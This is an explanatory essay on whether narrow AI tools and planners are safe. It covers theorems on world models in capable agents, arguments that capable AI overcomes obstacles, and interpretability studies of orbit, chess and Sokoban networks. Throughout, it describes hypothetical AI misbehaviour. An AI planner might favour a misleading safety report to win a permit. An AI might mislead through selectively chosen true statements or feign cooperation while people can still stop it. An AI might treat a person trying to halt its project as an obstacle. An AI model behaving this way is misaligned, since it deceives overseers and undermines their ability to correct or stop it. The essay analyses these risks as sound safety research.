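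Yet limiting a planner's output does limit the harm it can do, even when a powerful search produces that output. Suppose the engineers have surveyed 16 possible sites for the reactor and let a planner name one of them. The planner can convey only four bits, and it can't do worse than name the worst site on the list. Before they ask, the engineers can remove any site that would be a disaster. They can't check every possible free-form plan in this way, even if the plan is only two pages long. Yudkowsky's reply is strongest for free-form plans, and he set a very high standard for a useful one. He wanted a plan for a pivotal act, his term for an action large enough to stop others from building dangerous AI.

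In a later conversation with Yudkowsky, Ngo agreed that a large amount of consequentialism is very dangerous, but he disputed how well this one abstraction describes the systems people will build before highly consequentialist ones.

### Proofs, protein structures and construction plans

In another reply to Raemon's post, Ngo replaced "cure cancer" with other tasks, from beating a chess grandmaster and solving the Riemann hypothesis to founding a billion-dollar company and taking over the galaxy. The argument keeps the same form, but it clearly fails for chess, and he was willing to grant that it works for taking over the galaxy. We therefore can't tell from its form whether it works for curing cancer. One way to make progress is to look at what a tool outputs and what makes that output good.

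A machine-checked proof is a series of steps, and a simple program confirms that each follows from the rules. Finding the proof may take a long search with sub-goals, such as smaller theorems to prove on the way to a large one. Yudkowsky thought that a system for this would need some outer framework to direct its search, like the one in DeepMind's game-playing program AlphaZero. But he also thought it plausible that such a system could be superhuman at formal proof without being an agent. The steps it finds are steps of logic, and whether the proof passes the check doesn't depend on what anyone does afterwards, so including a manipulative message wouldn't help it pass.

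Yudkowsky mostly agreed with his opponents about proofs. He told Ngo that if a machine-readable proof of some theorem were enough to save the world, he would turn to that research at once, provided the system did not have to explain the theorem to people. To explain it, the system would need a model of its user, which was also the problem with Karnofsky's tool. In his comments on Ngo's document, Yudkowsky said he was "pretty fine" with an AI proving the Riemann hypothesis before the world ends.

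AlphaFold, another DeepMind program, takes the sequence of amino acids in a protein and predicts the shape into which the chain folds. The prediction is a claim about the physical world, so unlike a proof, it can turn out to be wrong when someone measures the protein. But the protein's shape is the same whatever people do with the prediction, so AlphaFold resembles the visual cortex recognising a mouse, and its output isn't a plan for achieving anything. Yudkowsky treated AlphaFold 2 as safe in the dialogue. He said that if designing protein factories that build microscopic machines were the same kind of problem as protein folding, people could perhaps do it safely with a later AlphaFold, but he didn't believe that it was.

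The objection applies in full to a construction plan for a device. The plan is good if following it produces a working device, so a good plan would overcome anything that might prevent this, including a person.

Many useful outputs fall between a prediction and a plan. Designing a drug, for example, means searching through molecules and choosing one for its predicted effect. Commenters on *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?* suggested two ways to keep such a search safe. The first is to limit what the test simulates. One commenter wrote that, with enough computing power, a program could test every arrangement of 100 atoms in a simulated vacuum to find the smallest one that works as a logic gate. A molecule that would make people careless about AI would score no better for it, because the simulation contains no people. Searching over much larger arrangements would be riskier,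 since one of them could be a computer that runs an AI.

The other suggestion is to limit the form of the output. If the search is for a chemical mixture to inject into a cancer patient, it is more likely to find one that kills both the cancer and the patient than one containing tiny robots that seize power and then research a cure. Such robots are possible in theory, but they would need a vast number of coordinated parts, and simple mixtures are much easier to find. If the search is instead for a program to run on a server, the program can't affect a patient without first gaining influence over people or equipment, and it could then easily gain more.

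### A fusion simulation with and without officials

simon's suggestion of leaving political risks out of a fusion simulation brings these points together. Suppose the simulation contains magnets, plasma, heat and metal that weakens with age, and the AI searches for the design that produces the most electricity over 30 simulated years. Yudkowsky's description fits this search, because the AI is choosing a design for where it leads through simulated time. But the only obstacles are physical, so the best design is the one that copes best with heat and worn metal.

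The engineers can also repeat the third step of the hypothetical planner, replacing imaginary conditions with real ones. They enter the measured strength of their own magnets and steel, and the AI returns a reactor design that suits those materials. This doesn't make the AI a planner for the engineers' country, because the simulation can't accept a description of a country. Yudkowsky's demonstration works only if the planner can accept as input the parts of the real world that make its plans dangerous.

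Now suppose the engineers also simulate officials who may refuse a permit, residents who may protest and a rival company that may sue, and score the AI on whether the reactor gets built. The search method is the same, and the AI still has no goal outside the simulation. But a slightly worse reactor with a misleading safety report may now score higher than a better one with an honest report.

If the engineers leave the officials out of the simulation, the AI may return a design that no regulator would allow. They can avoid some of this by entering the legal limits as fixed numbers, such as a maximum radiation dose at the site fence. The AI then has to find a design that meets those limits, because the simulation contains no one it could persuade to waive them. The engineers would still have to apply for the permit and answer the residents themselves.

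## Must a capable system contain a model of the world?

The fusion engineers could choose whether to put officials in their simulation. That choice would protect them little if every sufficiently capable AI had to learn a model of the whole world anyway. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved that an agent that reliably achieves a wide range of goals, each with several steps, must have learned to predict its environment. Their result rules out, for general agents, the roboticist Rodney Brooks's 1991 argument that a machine can behave intelligently without an internal model, by looking at the world and reacting to it. How the theorem applies to narrow tools depends on what counts as the environment and which agents it covers.

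### Agents, goals and regret

In the theorem, an environment has finitely many states and actions. If the agent takes action *a* in state *s*, the next state is *s′* with probability *P*(*s′* | *s*, *a*). These transition probabilities never change and depend only on the current state and action, which makes the environment a Markov process. The agent always sees the current state, has at least two actions, and can get from any state to any other. A world model here is a set of estimates of the transition probabilities with bounded error.

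A simple goal is to bring about a certain state or action now, at the next step, or eventually. Richens and colleagues build larger goals by combining simple ones in sequence or as alternatives. Their example is a maintenance robot that has to either repair a machine step by step or find an engineer and report the fault. The depth of a goal is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence.

The agent is a goal-conditioned policy, which is a rule that takes a goal and the history so far and returns the next action. It doesn't have to be perfect, but it has to satisfy a regret bound, which limits how far it falls short of the best possible agent:

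*P*(agent achieves goal) ≥ (1 − δ) × *P*(best possible agent achieves goal)

This has to hold for every goal up to some depth *n*. If the best possible robot would succeed 80% of the time and δ is 0.25, the actual robot has to succeed at least 60% of the time. Richens and colleagues assume nothing about how developers built or trained the agent.

### A bet on a lever

The proof recovers the transition probabilities from the agent's choices alone. Suppose a machine has a lever that turns on a light with probability *p*, and the machine resets after each pull. We don't know *p*, but we have an agent that satisfies the regret bound. We give it a goal with two alternatives:

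- ring the red bell, then pull the lever 100 times and have the light come on at most *k* times
- ring the blue bell, then pull the lever 100 times and have the light come on more than *k* times

The agent can't influence the light, so it does best by ringing the bell for the likelier alternative. Its first action is therefore a bet on the lever. We repeat the question with larger and larger values of *k* and note when the agent switches from blue to red. If *p* is 0.7, the chances near the switch are:

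| *k* | At most *k* successes | More than *k* successes | Bell a perfect agent rings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 68 | 0.367 | 0.633 | blue |
| 69 | 0.451 | 0.549 | blue |
| 70 | 0.538 | 0.462 | red |
| 71 | 0.623 | 0.377 | red |

A perfect agent switches at 70, the median number of successes, so we estimate *p* as 70/100. An imperfect agent may ring the wrong bell when the two chances are close. With δ = 0.5, it may choose the worse alternative only if that alternative is at least half as likely as the better one. This holds from 68 to 71 but not at 67 or 72, so the agent must first ring the red bell somewhere from 68 to 72. We can therefore estimate *p* to within 0.02 even from this mediocre agent's choices.

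By asking similar questions about every state, action and result, we can recover the whole set of transition probabilities. For any agent that satisfies the regret bound, the error of each estimate is at most

√( 2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)) )

where *P* is the true probability and *n* is the goal depth. A hundred pulls make a goal of depth 201, because each pull involves two sub-goals (pulling the lever and getting the right result) and ringing the bell is one more. For our lever with δ = 0.5, the formula gives a maximum error of about 0.065. This is looser than the 0.02 we found directly because the formula has to cover every case.

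The error shrinks as the goals get deeper, even for agents that often fail. An agent with δ = 0.9 might achieve only a tenth of the best possible success rate, but its bets on 100 pulls still reveal *p* to within 0.145, and its bets on 10,000 pulls reveal it to within 0.0145. For nearly perfect agents, the error falls faster, roughly as δ/√*n* + 1/*n*.

Rare events are an exception. Suppose a second lever fails once in a thousand pulls. The chance of no failures in 500 pulls is about 61%, so a perfect agent makes the same bets as it would on a lever that never fails. An agent can therefore be competent at goals of this length without having learned that the lever can fail. Richens and colleagues conclude that agents with limited horizons need to learn only the more common transitions.

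### What the agent "contains"

The theorem shows that someone could work out the transition probabilities from the agent's behaviour, but not that the agent uses them to plan. An enormous table listing the right first action for every goal would also contain a world model in this sense, although it would do no forecasting. The theorem therefore doesn't show that a capable agent is a consequentialist reasoner.

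Even so, it is a stronger result than the "good regulator" theorem of Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby, often cited for the same conclusion. Conant and Ashby wrote in 1970 that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. Richens and colleagues object that the proof shows much less. Under several strong assumptions, it shows that a regulator that keeps its system as predictable as possible must respond to each state in a fixed way. Conant and Ashby count this fixed response as a model, even if it is the same in every state. By that definition, a heater that always runs at the same power would be a model of the room, although nobody could use it to predict the temperature.

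The theorems that economists and philosophers use to describe rational choice have a similar gap. Leonard Savage showed in the 1950s that if someone's preferences satisfy certain rules, we can describe their choices as maximising expected value according to some set of beliefs, but those beliefs can be entirely false. The lever method, by contrast, recovers how often the lever really works, because the regret bound measures the agent against what happens.

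Richens and colleagues also tested the method on a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained agents on between 500 and 10,000 steps of random experience, then estimated the transition probabilities from the agents' choices. For goals of depth 50, the average error fell from 0.157 with the least training to 0.034 with the most. Every agent failed completely on some goals, so the theorem's guarantee didn't apply to them, but the estimates were still good on average. The researchers had built these agents with an explicit world model, which the method had no access to. The experiment therefore supports the extraction method, but it isn't evidence that agents built without a model acquire one.

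### Looking one step ahead

Richens and colleagues proved nearly the opposite for agents that pursue only immediate results. Even if such an agent is perfect at every goal it can achieve with its next action, an observer cannot narrow down the transition probabilities from its choices.

Suppose an agent can pull either of two levers, and its goal is to have the light on at the next step. Pulling the left lever is correct if it works 90% of the time and the right lever works 20%. It is also correct if the figures are 3% and 1%, or if the levers are equally good. The agent needs to know which lever is at least as good as the other, but not how often either works. In the bell example, the agent did need to know how often a lever works, because it had to compare the lever's successes with its failures. That comparison takes a goal with more than one step.

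Like the one-step agent, the plasma solver gives one answer, which the engineers score immediately. The theorem therefore gives no reason to think that a good solver needs a model of what happens after it answers, though it doesn't rule out that the solver has one. The theorem also doesn't apply to systems that output forecasts. A weather model that gives an accurate chance of rain contains a model of the weather, because it computes that chance from one, even if it forecasts only a short time ahead.

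### Randomness, hidden states and broken wires

The original theorem covers agents that never choose at random and always see the state they are in. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both conditions.

For an agent that chooses at random, we record how often it rings each bell and look for the point where it starts to favour red. This works only if δ is below one half, because an agent that tosses a coin to choose a bell always has at least half the best possible chance of success, and we can learn nothing about the lever from its choices. For any fixed δ below one half, the error falls in proportion to 1/√*n*, though the estimates are less precise than before. For our lever with 100 pulls and δ = 0.2, Cifuentes guarantees an error of at most 0.081, compared with 0.051 for an agent that doesn't randomise.

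Cifuentes also found that simpler goals are enough. We can ask a non-random agent to choose between a run of successes and a run of failures, rather than use goals that count successes. If *p* is 0.7, a perfect agent prefers three successes in a row (34%) to one failure (30%), but prefers one failure to four successes in a row (24%). From those two choices, we can tell that *p* is between 0.68 and 0.73. With longer runs, the error shrinks in proportion to (log *n*)/*n*, and this also holds for imperfect agents with δ below one half. An agent can therefore be much less general than Richens and colleagues assumed and still reveal a model of its environment.

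The result for hidden states is stranger. Suppose the agent never finds out whether the light came on. After ringing a bell, it can act at random, because with no time limit it will eventually pull the lever 100 times. But to ring the right bell, it still has to know how often the lever works. Cifuentes explains that this happens because the goals refer to the real state of the light, so the agent can achieve a goal without knowing that it has.

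If the goals refer only to what the agent observes, the conclusion can fail. For example, an agent whose observations never change can do as well as possible without knowing anything about the hidden states. Cifuentes leaves open how much an agent must know in less extreme cases.

Whether a tool needs a model of the world depends partly on how engineers score it. If they score the reactor manager on whether anyone took a bribe in an office it can't observe, and it does well across many such goals, it has to contain some information about the people in that office. The solver can do well without that information because its score depends only on the plasma equation.

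An agent needs still more knowledge if its environment can change. Richens and Tom Everitt showed in 2024 that an agent able to adapt to a large enough set of changes must have learned a causal model, which represents what causes what as well as what tends to follow what. Suppose the lever turns on a light and a buzzer together. An agent can achieve any goal involving them without knowing whether the light's circuit powers the buzzer or the reverse, unless someone might cut one of the wires. The Pong agents that followed the opponent's paddle lacked this kind of knowledge, so they failed when the opponent became invisible.

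### Which world?

The "world" in these theorems is the environment in which the agent is competent. Suppose a chess agent plays one game after another against the same opponent, and we can ask it to reach any of a wide range of positions in a given order. If it does this well, it must contain a model of how the pieces move and how this opponent tends to reply. The proof doesn't show that it has a model of its power supply or the room it's in, because those aren't part of the game and none of its goals involve them.

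Even this result has little bearing on an ordinary chess engine such as Stockfish, which has only one goal. The proof only works for an agent that can pursue many different goals, because each lever question uses a different one. An agent that only has to turn on the light can keep pulling the lever without knowing whether it works 20% or 90% of the time. Chess is hard enough that an engine probably needs some model of the game to win, but the theorem doesn't prove this.

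The theorem also sets only a minimum on what a competent agent knows about its environment, and it doesn't rule out knowledge of other things. Richens and colleagues show that a general chess agent has to learn chess. Any reason to expect it to know nothing about its power supply has to come from elsewhere, such as simon's argument that, given what training rewards, the agent has no reason to learn anything besides chess.

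But the theorem does count against one way to make a general agent safe, which is to keep it ignorant of how people behave. To the extent that the real world resembles the theorem's environment, an agent that is good at many goals that depend on people must be able to predict people. A reactor manager therefore couldn't do whatever its engineers ask involving suppliers, courts and planning officers while knowing nothing about how these people behave. The same reasoning applies to the manager's own computer if it can fail or lose power and the manager's goals depend on whether it does.

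Richens and colleagues see a benefit for safety here. To check an agent's plans, developers need a model of its environment, and they could extract one from the agent itself. The extracted model would get more accurate as the agent became more capable, which is when they would need it most. But developers couldn't use this method to find out whether a chess agent secretly knows about its power supply, because the method works by giving the agent goals, and a chess agent can't accept a goal about a power supply.

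### The argument from new obstacles

Since a table of correct actions would satisfy the theorem, someone could still hope for a capable system that doesn't plan. Gillen and Barnett have an argument against this that doesn't use the theorem. Barnett and Gillen (2024), in *Without Fundamental Advances, Misalignment and Catastrophe Are the Default Outcomes*, consider AI that could do science on the scale of the Apollo programme or the discovery of quantum mechanics. The argument has four steps:

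1. People can describe such a task only by its outcome, because nobody knows in advance which actions will achieve it. Someone can follow a recipe for a cake, but there is no recipe for curing cancer.
2. The work will run into many different obstacles that nobody can predict and that don't resemble earlier ones.
3. No one can work out a response to every possible obstacle beforehand, so the AI has to find responses as the obstacles appear. What the successful responses have in common is that they still lead to the outcome.
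4. An AI that can do this will behave as if it chooses its actions to achieve the outcome, whatever is going on inside it.

In the fusion project, a steel supplier may go bankrupt in the third year, and the replacement steel may crack when it gets hot. A manager that follows a list of fixed responses will fail at the first problem that isn't on the list. A manager that can handle a hundred such surprises will probably handle the next one. The worry, which Soares raised about plans, is that it would treat a person who wants to stop the project as one more obstacle.

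Gillen and Barnett accept that such an AI might plan imperfectly and might pursue its goal within constraints, such as a rule against making false statements. But they expect simple constraints to fail under pressure, because an AI that is searching for ways to reach an outcome will also find ways round the constraints. For example, it could mislead someone by choosing which true statements to make.

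Barnett and Gillen also limit their argument to certain tasks. They accept that AI could easily be both safe and capable of useful work such as writing fairly simple programs. Their argument is about research that requires a wide range of skills and has a huge number of possible approaches, few of which succeed. They expect the AI to learn new facts and skills during this research, without people directing what it learns.

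The third step is convincing. A table large enough to cover every surprise in a ten-year project is impossible in practice, so the system needs some way to work out what its options lead to. Richens and colleagues similarly argue that where an agent can't learn beforehand how its environment works, nothing guarantees success at long tasks, so it has to keep learning as it goes. But their theorem can't prove Gillen and Barnett's conclusion, because it assumes an environment with a fixed list of states, where nothing truly new can happen.

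The argument is weaker as a reason to fear every AI that does hard science, because the kind of obstacle matters. A program searching for a proof meets obstacles that nobody has seen before, such as a promising lemma that turns out to be false. It then has to look for another route to the theorem, and may well be a consequentialist reasoner within mathematics. But none of these obstacles is a person or an off switch, so getting past them doesn't require a model of either. A manager that can cope with a bankrupt supplier, however, has to know something about how people and companies behave. An AI's skill at overcoming obstacles shows how well it can plan about the parts of the world those obstacles come from.

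### The Riemann hypothesis as a test

In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, used the company's model Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been unsolved since 1859. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that the proof is 17 million lines long in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. Independent mathematicians confirmed the proof within a day using several checking programs.

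A reader of Barnett and Gillen's work then commented that treating AI that does novel science as dangerous had been a mistake, since the AI involved had apparently behaved well. Snider (2026), in *Riemann is Good News For Alignment*, makes a similar case. He argues that AI became superhuman at research before it could act independently across the real world, and he considers this order lucky for safety because the companies were training their models for both. He adds that AI hasn't gone through a "sharp left turn", in which its abilities spread to many new areas but its good behaviour doesn't.

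The objection does refute a simple version of the argument, in which any AI able to do science this hard will be too dangerous to use. If proving Fermat's Last Theorem is hard enough to be on Barnett and Gillen's list, so is proving the Riemann hypothesis. The objection also counts against a well-known story from Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, in which an AI asked to prove the Riemann hypothesis turns the solar system into computing hardware, because the problem turned out to be solvable without anything like that.

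But the proof doesn't refute the argument from obstacles, because the obstacles were all mathematical and a person was in charge throughout. Häggström (2026), in *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?*, describes the proof as the product of "judicious and patient prompting" of an unreleased model. Barnett and Gillen were concerned with AI that does nearly all of a project's work. They estimate that an AI that makes research 30 times faster would do 97% of the work.

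Good behaviour on one such project is also weak evidence about an AI's goals. Gillen and Barnett expect an AI with bad goals to cooperate, or appear to, while people can still stop it. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of visible misbehaviour during the proof was 5% if they are right about its goals and 1% if they are wrong. Seeing none multiplies the odds that they are right by 0.95/0.99, or about 0.96, which hardly changes them. Good behaviour can't count in favour of their view either, even though the view predicts it for now, so they need other evidence.

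The proof is also weak evidence about whether a narrow tool would be safe. Claude is a general model trained on vast amounts of human writing, so it knows about people, computers and Anthropic. Ignorance of the outside world therefore wasn't what kept it from causing trouble. This suggests that a system with a broad world model can work in a closed domain without treating people as obstacles, at least under supervision.

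Yudkowsky had little objection in 2021 to an AI proving the Riemann hypothesis, but in 2026 he saw the proof as a warning because of the methods behind it. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a statement in which he expected these methods to work for anything that people can test definitively, including making AI better at building AI. He compared the result to a private company producing a million tons of partly enriched uranium. Williams instead raises the possibility that this kind of intelligence doesn't extend far beyond abstract subjects such as mathematics and programming, so the same models might still struggle to plan a wedding.

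A long biology project would be a better test. The reader who raised the objection wrote that it would not be surprising if AI made a Nobel-worthy discovery in biology within the next few months. An AI that spent years running a project aimed at such a discovery, choosing experiments and dealing with suppliers and regulators as problems arose, would face the kinds of obstacles Gillen and Barnett had in mind. If it behaved well, especially when someone tried to stop the project, that would be much stronger evidence against their argument.

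## What do models trained on a single domain learn?

Claude is a general model, so its proof of the Riemann hypothesis can't show what a network learns from training on a single domain. Yudkowsky and Ngo made different predictions about such networks in their 2021 conversation. Researchers have since examined the internals of networks trained only on planetary orbits, simulated fluids, chess or a box-pushing puzzle.

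### Red cars and blue cars

Yudkowsky argued that it would be very hard to build a system that drives red cars well but isn't close to being able to drive blue ones. He reasoned that whatever gradient descent finds that works for red cars will nearly work for blue cars too. Developers might train the system to refuse to drive blue cars, but it would still be close to having the ability. Similarly, he expected that an AI good enough at most valuable kinds of science would be close to having other abilities, including manipulating people. He pointed out that people can design cars even though the brain has a part for vision but none for designing cars. He also cited GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, which had a simpler design and could do more kinds of task than he had expected.

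Ngo thought the outcome depended on what training rewards. Almost every organism models itself, but he thought an AI would be very unlikely to learn to do so without strong pressure from training. Long-term memory was another of his examples, since an AI that learns from experiments lasting hours or days might reason very well but lose track of what it was doing after a month. Yudkowsky replied that Transformer-XL, a language model trained on stretches of roughly 380 tokens (word fragments), could then handle about 4,000. Ngo wasn't surprised that it could handle stretches about ten times longer than those it trained on.

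The car metaphor doesn't settle how different two tasks must be before skill at one stops bringing skill at the other. Predicting a planet's path and calculating the force on it seem as close as red and blue cars, but predicting its path and deceiving an engineer don't. But Yudkowsky and Ngo did agree on a test for shallow learning. A system that has only memorised many small patterns should fail on examples slightly outside its training data.

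### A network that predicts orbits

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) ran a test of this kind by training a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on 10 million simulated solar systems. The network received the positions of a sun and up to ten planets at regular intervals and had to predict the next positions. Its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in position, even in solar systems outside its training data.

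The simulations followed Newton's law of gravity, in which the force between a sun and a planet is proportional to *m*₁*m*₂/*r*², where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are their masses and *r* is the distance between them. A network that had learned this law should need only a few examples to predict forces. The researchers fine-tuned the network (trained it further) on 1% of the true forces in our solar system, but its predictions for the other 99% were poor.

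They then fine-tuned it on the strength of the force in a much larger set of simulated systems. To find out what rule its answers followed, they used symbolic regression, a computer search for a formula that fits a set of numbers. They did this for five separate samples of solar systems and got five different formulas, all wrong. One of them was

force ∝ cos(cos(2.19 *m*₁))

which doesn't include distance at all. When the researchers gave a simpler method the true masses, positions and velocities, the same search found Newton's law every time.

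Force is only one quantity, so Vafa and colleagues also designed a more general test. In Newton's theory, a solar system's state consists of its masses, relative positions and relative velocities, and it determines what happens next. The researchers invented 100 quantities that depended only on the state and fine-tuned a separate copy of the network on 100 examples of each. If the network had organised orbits by state, its copies should have made similar predictions for similar states. Instead, they often made different predictions for similar states and similar predictions for very different ones.

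Researchers trained networks to continue lists of moves in the board game Othello, then fine-tuned one to reconstruct the board. It often put pieces in the wrong places, but the legal moves on its mistaken board frequently matched those on the real one. It had learned as much about the board as it needed to predict a legal move. This fits Ngo's prediction well, because the network lacked knowledge that training didn't reward, even about its own game.

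### Did the test destroy what it was looking for?

Fine-tuning changes the network under test, and Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Observer Effect in World Models* that this can erase the physics researchers are trying to find. They left networks unchanged and used a linear probe, which estimates a quantity, such as a force, as a weighted sum of a network's internal numbers. On systems outside the range of the training data, the probe's estimates could correlate above 0.90 with the true values. After fine-tuning, the correlation could fall to about 0.05.

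In a repeat of the orbit experiment, fine-tuning made the network discard quantities that change along an orbit, such as speed and distance, and rely on constants such as mass. This may explain the strange formulas, since three of the five contain a mass and no other variable.

Fine-tuning can also make a network look better than it is. In a simulated supernova, networks that predicted the explosion badly could still estimate its energy well after fine-tuning, because the fine-tuning used to test them had taught them to do so.

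But a linear probe shows only that information is present. As Vafa and colleagues point out, researchers may be able to read several different descriptions of the world from the same network, and a probe can't show which one the network uses. The probe suggests that the orbit network contained much of what it needed to calculate forces, but fine-tuning suggests that this information did little to help it learn the new task. Yudkowsky could fairly say that the network was close to having the second ability, but a few examples were not enough to bring it out.

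*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) gives a more basic reason for the original failure. Vafa and colleagues had divided each axis of space into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own code. The codes started out random, so the network had to learn which bins were next to each other. Because it learned this only roughly, it could not calculate distances well.

Liu and colleagues gave their networks exact coordinates instead, and added small errors to the training data so that the networks learned to recover from their own mistakes. They then varied how many past positions a network could use, and used linear probes to test for two sets of quantities. One set described the planet's elliptical path, the way Johannes Kepler described orbits before Newton, and the other described the force on the planet.

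| Past positions available | Variation in the ellipse recovered | Variation in the force recovered |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 90% | 99.9% |
| 100 | 99.8% | about 90% |

A network given 100 past positions can predict the next one by fitting an ellipse and continuing the curve. Two positions are too few to fit an ellipse, but they are enough to calculate the next position from the force. The network given 100 positions made better predictions, because a curve through many points is less sensitive to an error in any one of them. Developers who chose the more accurate network would therefore get the one that had learned less about forces.

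### When the inputs change

Suppose a planet is orbiting a star in a circle when the star suddenly loses half its mass. The planet is now moving at exactly escape speed, so it leaves and never returns. A network that continues the old curve would predict that the planet will be back where it started a year later. Someone who knew Newton's law of gravity could enter the new mass and predict the escape. Even Liu and colleagues' force-calculating network would probably get this wrong, because every star in its training data had the same mass.

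Larger networks for physics have a similar weakness. A foundation model is a network that developers train on broad data and then reuse for many tasks. *Do Physics Foundation Models Learn Generalizable Physics?* (2026) reports 60,000 measurements of how such models perform on different physical systems, including under conditions unlike those in training. It concludes that they are "conditional rather than universal generalists", and that more data and larger models may not be enough to fix this.

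Some transfer does happen. *Emergent Transfer of a Physics Foundation Model from Simulation to Laboratory Turbulence* (Mukhopadhyay, Nixon and colleagues, 2026) reports a model that carries over from simulated fluids to real ones. *Building The Ph(ysical)AI Layer Of Machine Intelligence* (2026) describes a more surprising case, a network trained only on radio signals. The researchers froze the network and trained a simple readout to use its internal numbers for tasks on other kinds of data, including images, speech and earthquake recordings. On tasks that depend on physical structure, it came within 3.2% of CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions, with 76 times fewer parameters.

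This result supports Yudkowsky, since what a network learns from radio waves is also useful for sound waves. But the designers deliberately built general principles of signals into the network, so the transfer didn't come from narrow training alone. They also see the network as a base to which other systems could add reasoning about meaning. A network can have features that would help with speech without representing the people who speak.

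AlphaFold raises a similar question about proteins. It might predict a protein's shape from something like the forces between atoms, or it might recognise similarities to proteins whose shapes are in its training data. High accuracy on familiar kinds of protein fits both explanations. To tell them apart, researchers could change a few amino acids so that the physics favours a new shape while the sequence stays nearly the same, then check whether AlphaFold predicts the new shape.

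A tool that has learned a domain's laws poorly is unsafe when people rely on it under new conditions. The fusion engineers can catch a bad answer from their plasma solver by checking it against the equation. But suppose they also have a network that warns them when the plasma is about to touch the reactor wall, and it has been right 99.9% of the time on five years of records. They then install stronger magnets, and the plasma behaves in ways that those records don't cover. The network may keep making confident predictions, and the engineers won't know that one is wrong until the plasma damages the wall.

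The network's lack of knowledge about people doesn't prevent this, but better testing would help. *Foundation Models for Astrophysics* (2026) says that researchers who extract a formula from a network should check it on conditions left out of the training data and on extreme cases. Checking extreme cases would quickly rule out the formula with two cosines, since it gives the same force everywhere, while gravity should fade to nothing at great distances. For the warning network, the engineers could leave every record with unusually strong magnetic fields out of the training data and test the network on those first. This would still not cover fields stronger than any they have recorded.

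### Look-ahead in a chess network

The orbit network failed to learn a law that held throughout its data, but some game-playing networks have learned a skill that nobody programmed into them. The chess engine Leela Chess Zero normally combines a neural network with a program that searches through possible moves. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studies the network without the search program. The network still plays very well, although it picks each move in a single pass through 15 layers of calculation. The researchers investigated whether it works out future moves or relies on rules of thumb about the current position.

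The study used about 22,500 puzzles that Leela's network solved and a weaker network did not. In one, White gives up a knight, Black takes it, and White's rook then delivers checkmate. White would have no reason to give up the knight without the rook move that follows.

Their main method was activation patching:

1. They ran the network on a puzzle and recorded the probability it gave to the correct move.
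2. They made a small change to the board, such as removing a piece, that changed which move Leela preferred.
3. They ran the network on the original puzzle again, but replaced its internal numbers for one square with those from the altered board.
4. If the correct move became much less likely, the numbers for that square must have held something the network needed.

The square where White's second move would land was unusually important. Replacing its numbers in one of the later layers would, on average, reduce a 50% probability of the correct first move to 13%. The altered square and the square where the first move lands matter for obvious reasons. Among the remaining squares, replacing the numbers for even the most important one in each puzzle would reduce the probability only to about 37%.

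The researchers also trained a simple probe that read White's second move from the network's internal numbers with 92% accuracy. The same kind of probe was only 15% accurate on an untrained copy of the network, so the probe was not working out the moves by itself. Together with the patching results, this is good evidence that the network represents a future move and uses it.

The evidence covers only puzzles that the researchers chose because they were likely to require look-ahead. The network's training also encouraged look-ahead to some extent, because the network learned to imitate moves that an earlier version of Leela had found with the help of its search program.

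Cruz (2025) reports in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* that the network can process positions up to seven moves ahead and considers several lines of play. Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) found in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* that a newer Leela network processes candidate moves largely in parallel.

However, the network doesn't always play the move its look-ahead finds. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) examines which move the network would choose if it stopped at each layer. In thousands of puzzles, the middle layers had the winning move but the final layers replaced it, usually with a quieter one. Nearly half of these puzzles ended in checkmate. When the researchers weakened the network's preference for safe play, it solved 71.7% of them. So a network can have abilities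 that its choices hide, and finding a planning process inside it doesn't show how often that process controls what it does.

### Planning in Sokoban

Sokoban provides cleaner evidence, because researchers have studied networks that learned it by trial and error without copying a search program. The player pushes boxes onto marked targets in a small warehouse but can't pull them, so one push into a corner can make the puzzle unsolvable.

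In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) examined a network that plays a box-pushing game but has no built-in model of it. They first guessed that the network might plan by representing, for each square, the direction in which it will next push a box off that square, if any. Using linear probes, they could read these directions from the network's internal numbers far better than from the board itself. Drawn as arrows, the directions formed routes from boxes to targets.

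The routes appeared before the player moved. They grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and some changed when a wall turned out to block the way. The plans became more accurate when the player had to stand still for the first five steps.

The researchers then tried to change the plans. They built levels with a short route, which the network would normally take, and a long one. They adjusted the network's internal numbers so that the short route was marked "never" and the first step of the long route pointed the right way. The player then walked the long route in 90% to 99% of attempts, depending on which layer they adjusted. When the player had to push a box along the route, the adjustments worked in 56% to 81% of attempts. Adjustments in random directions worked in only 4% to 34%. Changing the arrows changed the whole route, which is strong evidence that the network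 uses them to decide what to do.

*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) traced the planning to particular weights in a similar network. The network's memory consists of 96 grids of numbers laid out like the board, and 59 of them hold parts of the plan. Clearing what those 59 had stored from earlier steps cut the rate of solved puzzles by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37. The weights that extend a route also contain part of the game's rules, such as which square a push leads to. The network had trained only on 10-by-10 boards, but it solved a 40-by-40 level when the researchers multiplied these weights by 1.4. This is close to Yudkowsky's picture of an ability that needs only a few changes to work somewhere new, though the new task was still Sokoban.

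Taufeeque and colleagues call their network a mesa-optimizer, meaning a trained system that pursues a goal through its own internal reasoning. They also found that its goal differs slightly from the training reward. Training penalised every step, but the network's plans don't represent how long a route is. It usually chooses short routes only because they join up first, and the researchers could exploit this to make it choose a longer one. The difference is harmless in Sokoban, but the designers would not have seen it by looking at the reward.

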